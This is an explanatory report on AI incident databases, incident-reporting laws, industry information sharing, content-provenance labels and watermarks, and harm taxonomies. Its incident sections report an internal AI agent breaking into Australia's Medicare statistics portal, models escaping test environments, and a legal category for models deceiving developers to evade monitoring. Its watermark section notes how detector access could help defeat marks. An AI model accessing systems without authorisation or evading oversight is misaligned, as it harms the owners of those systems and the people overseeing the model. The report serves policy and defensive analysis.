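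Incident counts also depend on how a database defines harm. AIID includes near harms, while the OECD separates incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly do so. If all three families found another number in time, AIID could still list the case, but the OECD would class it as a hazard. A rise in a yearly total may therefore reflect more harm, more press interest or a wider definition.

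Measuring the overlap between two databases would help to show how much both of them miss. Suppose one database has 400 incidents from a given year, another has 300, and 120 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the true total is

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The two databases have 580 different incidents between them, so an estimated total of 1,000 would leave about 420 in neither. The estimate assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Since both probably rely heavily on the press, a famous case is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither, which makes 1,000 too low. Poor matching inflates the estimate. If researchers recognised only 60 of the 120 shared incidents, because the records had different titles and no dates, their estimate would double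 to 2,000.

Even a complete list of incidents might not help engineers much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) argues that the independent databases often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. Most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society, and the developers, who have the logs, have shown little commitment to the databases. A newspaper can report that Heron gave out a dead number, but usually not which version or settings were in use.

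### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD framework is the main attempt at a common form for incidents. Its developers listed 88 criteria from four sources, including AIID, the OECD's own news monitor and its portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
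- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The framework makes the date, the country, the developer, and the system's name and version optional, so a report can satisfy it without identifying the AI system. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, and a member of the public may not know which model a chatbot uses. But somebody would need the optional fields to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

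Many of the fields have fixed options, which makes reports easier to compare, but some of these options leave a lot to judgement. The options for how the AI relates to the incident include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". For the helpline case, one person might choose "direct cause" because Heron gave the wrong number, and another might choose "human error" because Northlake hadn't updated its data.

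Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a framework before they set up their own schemes, because aligning them afterwards would be costly. They encourage national authorities to test the OECD framework and allow them to make more of its fields mandatory. Some governments use the framework internally, according to the survey by Longpre and colleagues. California's reporting law requires four items: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Only the description is also mandatory in the OECD framework. Converting a California report to the OECD format would leave the fields for severity and type of harm blank unless software or a person extracted that information from the report's text.

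### Legal duties to report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California and New York have since passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

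- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
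- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments aligned some of its key definitions with California's, though other provisions still differ (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

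The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. It also requires developers of the most advanced models to report to the EU's AI Office, and the code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The table uses the code's July 2025 version.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four critical safety incidents | A critical safety incident | A serious incident involving the model |
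| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Form | Four items, which the developer may amend later | May state the limits of the developer's knowledge if an outsider modified the model | An initial report, then updates and a final report |

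California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The deadlines start at different points, which matters as much as their length. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days, but the 72 hours begin only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. If Northlake finds a suspicious log and takes three weeks to decide what it means, it could miss California's deadline before New York's 72 hours begin. Two incidents recorded as "reported on time" could therefore have been reported after very different delays.

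Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the provision on modified models from the governor's approval text. The provision sensibly allows for missing facts, since a developer that releases its weights may have no logs from a company that retrained the model. A form with no way to mark information as missing would encourage developers to guess.

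New York's regulator can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, describes a similar power in California. If both states accepted the same federal scheme, a developer could file one report instead of two.

Outsiders will see little of what California collects. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially, and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share the reports with other parts of the state government or with the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. The first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions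 Code*. The forum post describes this annual report as anonymised and aggregated, so nobody outside government could match its totals to individual entries in AIID.

### Sharing between companies

Companies can also warn each other without waiting for an event serious enough to meet a legal threshold. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The participants in the first phase were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons.

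Under the agreement, recipients can use the information for purposes such as improving safeguards or designing safety tests, but not to build a better commercial product. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no figures or examples. It wants to include more developers and is exploring what to share with governments.

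The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would cover far more organisations. The Linux Foundation published the draft on 4 August 2026 for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the main events that members would report:

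- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. Intent wouldn't matter, so a company would still have to report an agent that broke into a real system it mistook for a simulation. Members would keep the prompts, the record of the agent's tool calls and its permissions, which databases built from news stories usually lack.

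The draft has a separate deadline for each audience. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. This lets a company send a warning before it knows the cause. The Frontier Model Forum says of reporting in general that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes the investigation is finished.

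SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose damaging details about themselves. Suppose Northlake reports that Heron broke into a hospital's server and attaches the logs. SAFE may keep the report confidential, but that doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering Northlake to hand it over, so Northlake's lawyers might prefer a vague report or none. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, which helped to write the draft, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. But companies may become more cautious once they have something embarrassing to report.

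OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the exchange most needs, also weren't members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when Cybersecurity Dive covered the draft in August. Models from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. On 14 September, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined the foundation, which gives SAFE a more established host. SAFE is not yet a working exchange, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments.

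### The Medicare breach in each scheme

A 2026 case shows how differently these schemes can treat one event. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

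OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The message went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinators learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

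The table compares the schemes, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. Any deadline would fall earlier if the company knew sooner.

| Scheme | Does the breach fit? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, at least as a near harm | None |
| OECD framework | Yes, probably as a hazard | None |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August, if it did |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | None |
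| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| SAFE draft | Yes, as unauthorised access | 18 August, for the confidential report |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, as a dangerous capability | None, since sharing is voluntary |

California's threshold excludes most events of this kind. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and as far as the published account shows, the agent deceived or exploited an outside server rather than OpenAI's own monitoring. State officials had already said the breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold. The EU's position is less clear because the victim was outside Europe and the model was internal. SAFE fits best, but it was a draft and OpenAI hadn't joined it.

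Even under a scheme that covered the breach, the victim might not have been warned. California's form goes to the state, and the Forum's information goes to other AI companies. Of the schemes in the table, only SAFE's draft explicitly requires warning the affected organisation, which in this case was the one that could fix the server.

An earlier warning could also have helped Australia's own agencies. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published an alert about OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The Medicare breach had happened five weeks earlier, but OpenAI's email did not arrive for almost another seven weeks.

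### Conflicting fields in the Medicare records

The records of this breach could disagree even if everyone filled them in honestly:

- **Type of record.** OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" in the server. From the government's side, an AI agent had hacked its portal. The first description leads to a flaw report about Services Australia's software, and the second to an incident report about OpenAI's agent. Both are correct, but a database that accepts only one type would lose half of the story.
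- **Date.** The breach happened on 19 June, OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. A database that used the date of the first news story would put the breach three months late.
- **Harm.** Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed non-public files. The prime minister said that it was not believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). One person might enter "no harm" and another "breach of confidential information". The right answer could also change as the investigation continued, so the record needs a date for each assessment.
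- **Number of incidents.** Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Depending on what investigators found and how a database groups events, the total could be anything from one to four.
- **System.** The agent was internal, so it may not have had a public name or version. An entry of "OpenAI agent" would be accurate but wouldn't show whether the same model was behind another incident.

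A crosswalk could reconcile the dates if each record specified which date it used, but the schemes would still differ on whether access to non-public files counts as harm.

The delay had little to do with any of these fields. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document the breach and at least another 29 to send the email. Services Australia then took about a day and a half to notice it. A form with a clear "AI agent involved" field might have helped staff recognise the email's importance, but it couldn't have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI sent it.

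### Separate forms for learning and enforcement

Some of the differences between these schemes are deliberate. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems try to support both learning and accountability. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs a frank account of every mistake. A regulator may use the same account to impose a fine, and a company that expects this will write less. Using one form for both purposes could therefore leave engineers and regulators with less information.

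The Frontier Model Forum makes the related argument that voluntary sharing should not trigger legal duties. If Northlake's warning to a competitor automatically became a report to a regulator, Northlake would have a reason not to send the warning. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter regulation, but Wei and Heim's evidence from other industries supports the argument.

The purposes also call for different reporting thresholds. Engineers can learn a lot from an agent that tried to break into a server and failed, as the Medicare agent apparently did at the first health agency. A regulator that received a report of every such attempt might overlook the few that needed urgent action. The facts about one incident may also be scattered, since the developer has the agent's logs, the victim has the server's, and users may know about harm that neither of them has noticed. Wei and Heim suggest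 that separate channels for these groups could collect more information than a single form.

Schemes that collect different information can still share a definition of "date" and a way of naming models. Wei and Heim mention one proposal for a federated system, in which government, industry and non-profits run their own schemes using the same reporting standard. For the Medicare breach, the tool calls could appear only on SAFE's form and the legal reasons only on California's, with the same incident number on both.

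A shared number would make duplicates much easier to find. But if OpenAI put the same number on a confidential report to SAFE and a public entry in AIID, a regulator or an injured party would know that the confidential report existed and could try to obtain it. A trusted body could instead keep the list of matching numbers private and publish only totals with duplicates removed. That would give researchers a better count while leaving companies some reason to be frank.

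## Labels and watermarks that show content was made by AI

A label showing that AI made a picture has to reach everyone who sees the picture, whereas flaw and incident reports go mostly to specialists. The file often passes through several companies' software before people see it. Each program has to read the label automatically, because people won't contact a company to ask about a photo in their feed.

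### From the generator to the feed

Say Northlake adds an image generator to Heron, and a user asks it for a picture of a flooded high street. The picture reaches other people in roughly five steps:

1. Heron generates the pixels.
2. A second program, called an encoder, changes the pixels very slightly to add a watermark.
3. Heron saves the file with metadata stating that AI made the picture, and signs some of that metadata.
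4. The user downloads the picture, perhaps crops it, and posts it on a social network.
5. The network's software looks for signals it recognises, decides whether to show a label, and makes its own compressed copy for the feed.

The watermark has to come before the signature, because changing the pixels later would break the match between the signed metadata and the file.

The simplest signal is Digital Source Type, a metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. It holds one value from a fixed list, such as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for content that an AI model generated. Ordinary photo software can read the field, but can also change or delete it because the field has no signature of its own.

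C2PA, known publicly as Content Credentials, is a more elaborate format written by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA manifest is a signed block of metadata containing statements about how, when and with what tool somebody made or edited a file. One of those statements can be the IPTC value. The manifest also contains a hash of the file's contents. Software can detect changes to the file or the statements by recalculating the hash and verifying the signature. A valid signature shows only which key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since. The statements can still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out.

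SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), it works with any company's image generator because the encoder adds it after generation. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) also describes versions for video, audio and text.

| Signal | What it holds | Who can read it | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTC Digital Source Type | One value, such as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" | Anyone | Deleting the metadata, or taking a screenshot |
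| C2PA manifest | Signed statements about origin, tools and edits | Anyone, with free software | The same, and re-encoding the file breaks the match with the hash |
| SynthID | A hidden signal of AI origin | Anyone with access to a matching detector | Heavy compression or editing |

The watermark is the least likely of these methods to be lost by accident. However, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that Google's detector missed it in a photo of a screen showing watermarked content.

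Social networks remove a lot of metadata. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to several platforms, and none of them kept the data on the video. Even if the first network labels Heron's picture correctly, a copy downloaded there and posted elsewhere may lack the manifest. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, a unique identifier in a watermark could lead software back to the original metadata. Someone would have to keep a copy of that metadata.

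### The audit of five platforms

In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how often these signals lead platforms to label content. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

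In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, only 169 of 516 posts had a correct label. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved, but the results were still poor.

LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score but missed different items. IPTC (2026) traced this to the signals that each company writes and reads. OpenAI and Google both put the Digital Source Type value inside a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's statements are more complex. Meta puts the same value in the ordinary IPTC field and doesn't appear to add a manifest. The table shows what happened to each company's content.

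| Platform | OpenAI (simpler C2PA) | Google (more complex C2PA) | Meta (IPTC field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, which reads C2PA | Labelled | Labelled | Missed |
| Pinterest, which reads IPTC and simpler C2PA | Labelled | Missed | Labelled |
| YouTube | Labelled | Unclear | Missed |
| TikTok | Unclear | Unclear | Missed |
| Instagram, which reads IPTC | Missed | Missed | Some labelled |

A rough calculation shows how much of the failure this explains. It assumes that each company's tools made a third of the items on every platform, which fits the two scores of 67%.

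- LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's items, or 33% of the total. The mismatch explains all of these.
- Instagram missed 90 of 105 images, or 86%. It doesn't seem to read C2PA, which explains the 70 images from OpenAI and Google. The other 20 would be Meta's own images, with a field that Instagram can read.
- YouTube missed about 50% and TikTok about 67%. Neither seems to read the IPTC field, which explains 33% on each.

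Giving the five platforms equal weight, the explained share of the missing labels is

(33 + 33 + 67 + 33 + 33) / (33 + 33 + 86 + 50 + 67) ≈ 74%

So mismatched signals could account for about three quarters of the failures. The real share may be lower because IPTC used the labels each platform shows to infer which signals it reads. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it. Some apparent mismatches may therefore be decisions not to show a label. Indicator also found that the device used to upload the content affected the result, which may explain some of the remaining quarter.

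The image generators recorded that AI had made the images, in machine-readable form and with the same vocabulary, but the platforms missed this because they looked in different parts of the file. Most of the settings missing from evaluation results, by contrast, were facts that nobody had recorded or published. The labelling problem should be easy to fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write both the ordinary field and a C2PA manifest. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own field, but the audit supports the advice. If Meta had added a manifest that LinkedIn could read, and Google had filled in the ordinary field for Pinterest, both platforms could have labelled everything.

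Better ways of reading labels and watermarks won't help with generators that add neither. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Partial labelling may also do some harm, because people who get used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled picture is real.

### When the signals contradict each other

A file with both a manifest and a watermark has a backup if one is lost, but the two can conflict. If somebody edits a watermarked AI picture, C2PA's specification allows the editing software to attach a manifest that records a human edit but omits the AI origin. The manifest's signature is valid and the watermark is still there, so software that checks only the manifest or only the watermark finds nothing wrong.

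Nemecek and colleagues showed that a public website for checking Content Credentials described the same picture as AI-generated or human-edited, depending on the attached manifest. The site warned that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate, but it didn't check for a watermark.

Their proposed solution is to check both signals and compare the results:

| Manifest | Watermark found | No watermark found |
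|---|---|---|
| Valid, mentions AI | Both indicate AI | The manifest alone indicates AI |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Contradiction | No sign of AI |
| Missing or invalid | The watermark alone indicates AI | No evidence either way |

The team tested the joint check on 3,500 files made from 500 AI images, some of them compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot, and it classified every file correctly. The conditions were favourable, because the team used a single, very robust watermark from Meta and controlled both the signing and the detection. With a weaker watermark, the misleading manifest might be the only signal left, in which case the joint check would find no contradiction.

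False alarms would also matter more on a real social network. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in Google's own tests, a version of SynthID detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations Google tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a network that checked 10 million genuine photos would wrongly find a watermark in about 10,000. A contradiction can also be innocent. For example, a photographer might use an AI tool to remove a lamp post, then save the picture in a program whose manifest mentions only the later edits. A contradiction is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but it doesn't prove deception.

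### What a valid C2PA manifest guarantees

A further problem is that software can accept a C2PA manifest when it shouldn't. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined version 2.2 of the specification, some of the programs that check manifests, and the scheme that certifies products as conforming. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, which means that they modelled the protocols mathematically to test whether the security goals hold. They found several ways in which the goals fail:

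- **Timestamps:** The signing software and the checking software can disagree on the trusted time of the signature, so an attacker could alter it. This matters if the dispute is about whether a photo was taken before or after an event.
- **Compromised certificates:** Conforming software can accept a manifest signed with a certificate that is already known to be compromised, because the rules for revoking certificates are inadequate.
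- **Unprotected parts of a file:** A manifest can exclude part of the file from the hash. Somebody can then change that part without the check failing.
- **Inconsistent results:** Programs that conform to the standard can reach different verdicts.

The certification scheme doesn't make up for these weaknesses. The version that Golaszewski and colleagues examined approved products without a technical review or defined requirements. They conclude that C2PA doesn't yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable use. Some of their suggested improvements are now in C2PA version 2.3 and in Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, so newer products may do better.

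How much this matters depends on the use. Northlake has no reason to forge a manifest on Heron's flood picture, so a social network can reasonably rely on the manifest to add an "AI-made" label. A court that needs proof that a war photo is genuine should be much more careful. Someone might also put a false AI label on a genuine photo to discredit it. The inconsistent verdicts are a problem for every use.

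### Who runs the detector

OpenAI began adding C2PA manifests to images in 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 19 May 2026) announced that the company was also adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes this as the first use of the watermark by a major rival of Google. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July.

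The two companies now share a watermark, SynthID. Other organisations need access to a detector to find it, and the company that runs the detector decides who gets access and on what terms. C2PA manifests are more open, because anyone can write a program that reads them.

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 6 October 2026. At launch it recognised marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. Rijo reports that the website has daily limits and bans bulk checks by software. A reporter could still use it to check one suspicious picture, but a social network with millions of uploads would need a separate service. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that Google was previewing one such service in May with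 Snap, Canva, Shutterstock and other chosen partners. OpenAI has offered developers its own detection service since July, but only for content from OpenAI's tools.

The operator also decides how strong a signal must be before the detector reports a watermark. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more marked files, so two operators could give different answers about the same picture. Anyone checking a file must also upload it to the operator. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a fingerprint of each for 24 hours, which could worry a journalist with a leaked photo.

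Restricting access to the detector has a good security rationale. Opening it to everyone would make the watermark easier to read but also easier to defeat, because an attacker with unlimited use of the detector could keep altering a picture until the watermark no longer showed up.

EBU reports that Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, instead of SynthID, and that TikTok has a detector for content from its parent company's tools. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 providers. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognised every test image from its own company.

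Someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try all of these detectors. That takes time, and the false alarms add up. In the EU, 82 companies have agreed to provide detectors under a voluntary code. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a genuine photo would be

1 − 0.999⁸² ≈ 8%

The code requires signatories to make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, either through a common standard that sends each query to the right detector or through a readable signpost in the content (IPTC, 2026). With a signpost, a checker could go straight to Northlake's detector for Heron's picture. Each company can keep its own watermark, but the companies still have to agree on the signpost.

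### Labelling laws and the formats they name

Laws in several places now require labels, but they differ in how closely they specify the format.

| Place | Duty on AI tools | Duty on platforms or publishers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their AI origin | Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | None named |
| California | Add hidden disclosures, offer visible ones, and provide a free detector | From January 2027, large platforms must detect and display provenance data | None named, but refers to "widely adopted specifications" |
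| China | Add visible labels where required, and metadata labels | Platforms must check the metadata and label AI content | A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 |
| India | Add visible labels, plus permanent metadata or a similar mechanism where feasible | Large platforms must ask users to declare AI content and check what they declare | None named |

The EU's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that don't mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change the material are exempt.

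The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. In IPTC's view, no existing technique meets all four requirements. The voluntary code therefore combines signed metadata with a watermark. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC argues that no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata. Google announced in July that it was signing the code (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

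*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on the day the grace period for the EU's marking requirement ended, reported that the EU was still working on a common marking standard and rules for interoperable detection. A company can now be fined for leaving out the mark, but two companies can both comply using marks that neither can read in the other's files.

California's law also took effect on 2 August. It covers AI tools with more than a million monthly users and requires the hidden disclosure to include the provider's name, the system and its version, and the time, but it doesn't specify a format. TechInformed gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, and they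 can no longer knowingly strip it if they can technically avoid doing so. C2PA should qualify, and the IPTC field may too. If both do, LinkedIn and Instagram will each have to read the signal it seemed to ignore in the March audit.

The same law applies to sites that host downloadable AI models. From January, they must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That could lead some of the smaller generators that now add no disclosures to start adding them, although users who download a model can often alter it.

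China has gone furthest towards a single format. Its labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and the accompanying standard specifies the metadata fields that carry the label, so platforms in China know which fields to check. Software elsewhere may not recognise those fields, so a company that sells an image generator in both China and Europe will probably have to write two sets of metadata into the same file. India's rules, from February 2026, let companies choose the technique.

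### Privacy objections and replies

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that a C2PA manifest can include the creator's identity, the exact location and the time. A photographer might want credit for a picture of a protest, but someone who filmed the protest from a bedroom window might be in danger if the file revealed their address.

Supporters of C2PA reply that the specification says products should let people choose whether to include such details, and that it allows some sensitive information to be removed later. The World Privacy Forum acknowledges these protections but doubts they are sufficient. Some types of statement can't be removed, and products may not follow the guidance. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms acknowledges that removed information may still be accessible in some cases, and that governments could misuse the system. The choice may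 also become less free over time, because people who leave out a manifest for their own safety will look less credible if viewers come to distrust pictures without one.

These objections are much stronger for cameras than for AI generators. Heron's flood picture needs a value meaning "AI made this" and perhaps the name of the tool, neither of which identifies the user. The EU's code encourages companies to keep sensitive details out of the metadata and, where such details are necessary or the user asks for them, to store them separately from the AI label. A platform could then read the label without collecting anything about the person who made the picture.

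## Categories of harmful content and reasons for refusal

A provenance label can show that Heron made a picture, but not whether Heron should have made it. Northlake has a list of content that Heron must refuse to produce, and its competitors have lists for their own models. People call such a list a refusal taxonomy, but they also use the term for classifications of how far a model complied or why it declined.

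Suppose a user asks Heron for a fake invoice to send to a pensioner, and Heron writes most of it but leaves out the payment details. The harm category is fraud and the degree of compliance is partial. The reason is the one Heron gave for leaving out the details, if it gave one, which might be Northlake's rules or the harm to the pensioner. A record with only one of these entries can mislead, because "fraud" alone, for example, doesn't show whether Heron helped.

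### Harm categories side by side

Lists of harms vary in length. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) counts 12 categories in the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, and 14 in Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has 4. A longer list doesn't necessarily cover more harms. For example, OpenAI has three categories for self-harm, while Azure has one.

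*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 guard systems on RabakBench, a collection of texts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. RabakBench has six harm categories, some with two levels of severity. Eleven of the guards had their own lists, like the ones discussed here, so the team had to map each list to the six categories. The table shows three of these mappings. The mappings don't include MLCommons' list because it belongs to a benchmark, not a guard.

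| RabakBench | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | Hate; threatening hate | Hate |
| Insults | Defamation | Harassment | Hate |
| Sexual | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation | Sexual; sexual content involving minors | Sexual |
| Physical violence | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | Violence; graphic violence; threatening harassment; threatening hate; violent illicit acts | Violence |
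| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm; self-harm intent; self-harm instructions | Self-harm |
| Other misconduct | Non-violent crimes; violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons | Illicit acts; violent illicit acts | Violence |
| No counterpart | Specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections | None | None |

Converting Llama Guard's records into RabakBench's categories can split some labels and merge others. A request for help with an assault, which falls under "violent crimes" in Llama Guard, counts as both physical violence and illegal misconduct in RabakBench. "Sex-related crimes" and "child sexual exploitation" both become explicit sexual content plus illegal misconduct, so anyone who received only the converted record couldn't tell from these labels whether the case involved a child. Converting the record back wouldn't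 recover that fact. FLARE-AI includes a question about it that comes before a report is accepted.

Chua and colleagues left four of Llama Guard's categories unmapped. This can affect test scores, because they counted a text as flagged only if the guard put it in a mapped category. One of RabakBench's examples of misconduct is a question about how to record someone secretly. If a guard flagged that question only as a privacy problem, the study would have counted it as a miss.

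Some of the matches are also only approximate. Llama Guard's "defamation" covers false statements likely to damage a living person's reputation, while RabakBench's examples of insults include a rude remark about someone's singing. Both have a "hate" category, but RabakBench's follows the traits that Singapore protects, which don't include sexuality. Abuse about a person's sexuality is therefore an insult in RabakBench, although many other definitions would count it as hate.

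Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise, so they mainly report whether each guard flagged a text at all. Even on this simpler test, results varied widely by language. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, the guard model WildGuard scored 78.9 out of 100 on the Singlish texts and 2.3 on Tamil translations of the same texts. If Northlake reports that its filter covers hate, the bank still needs to know which languages that coverage applies to.

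### A harm that no list names

A crosswalk can only connect written categories. For their audit, Egal and Taskin collected 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, including several for child safety. By their count, 104 of the definitions describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent and 15 describe the user's own situation. The other 30 were too vague to classify.

Counts of harmful content can differ widely depending on whether categories describe the model's output or the user's intent. All 14 of Llama Guard's categories describe output, and all 14 in Anthropic's usage policy describe intent. In Northlake's test, Heron helped with 8 of 200 fraud requests. A field named "fraud" could therefore record 200 cases if it counts intent, or 8 if it counts output.

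None of the 15 categories about the user's situation covers harm that another person is doing to the user. A child getting help with homework might mention that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend got angry. The taxonomies include child abuse only as content that a model must not produce or a request that it must refuse, so even a perfect crosswalk between all 17 would have no row for what this child said.

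Egal and Taskin then tried five invented conversations on six chatbots. None of the 30 responses included the open, non-leading follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. However, all six chatbots recognised the abuse when the child described a friend's experience and asked how to keep it secret.

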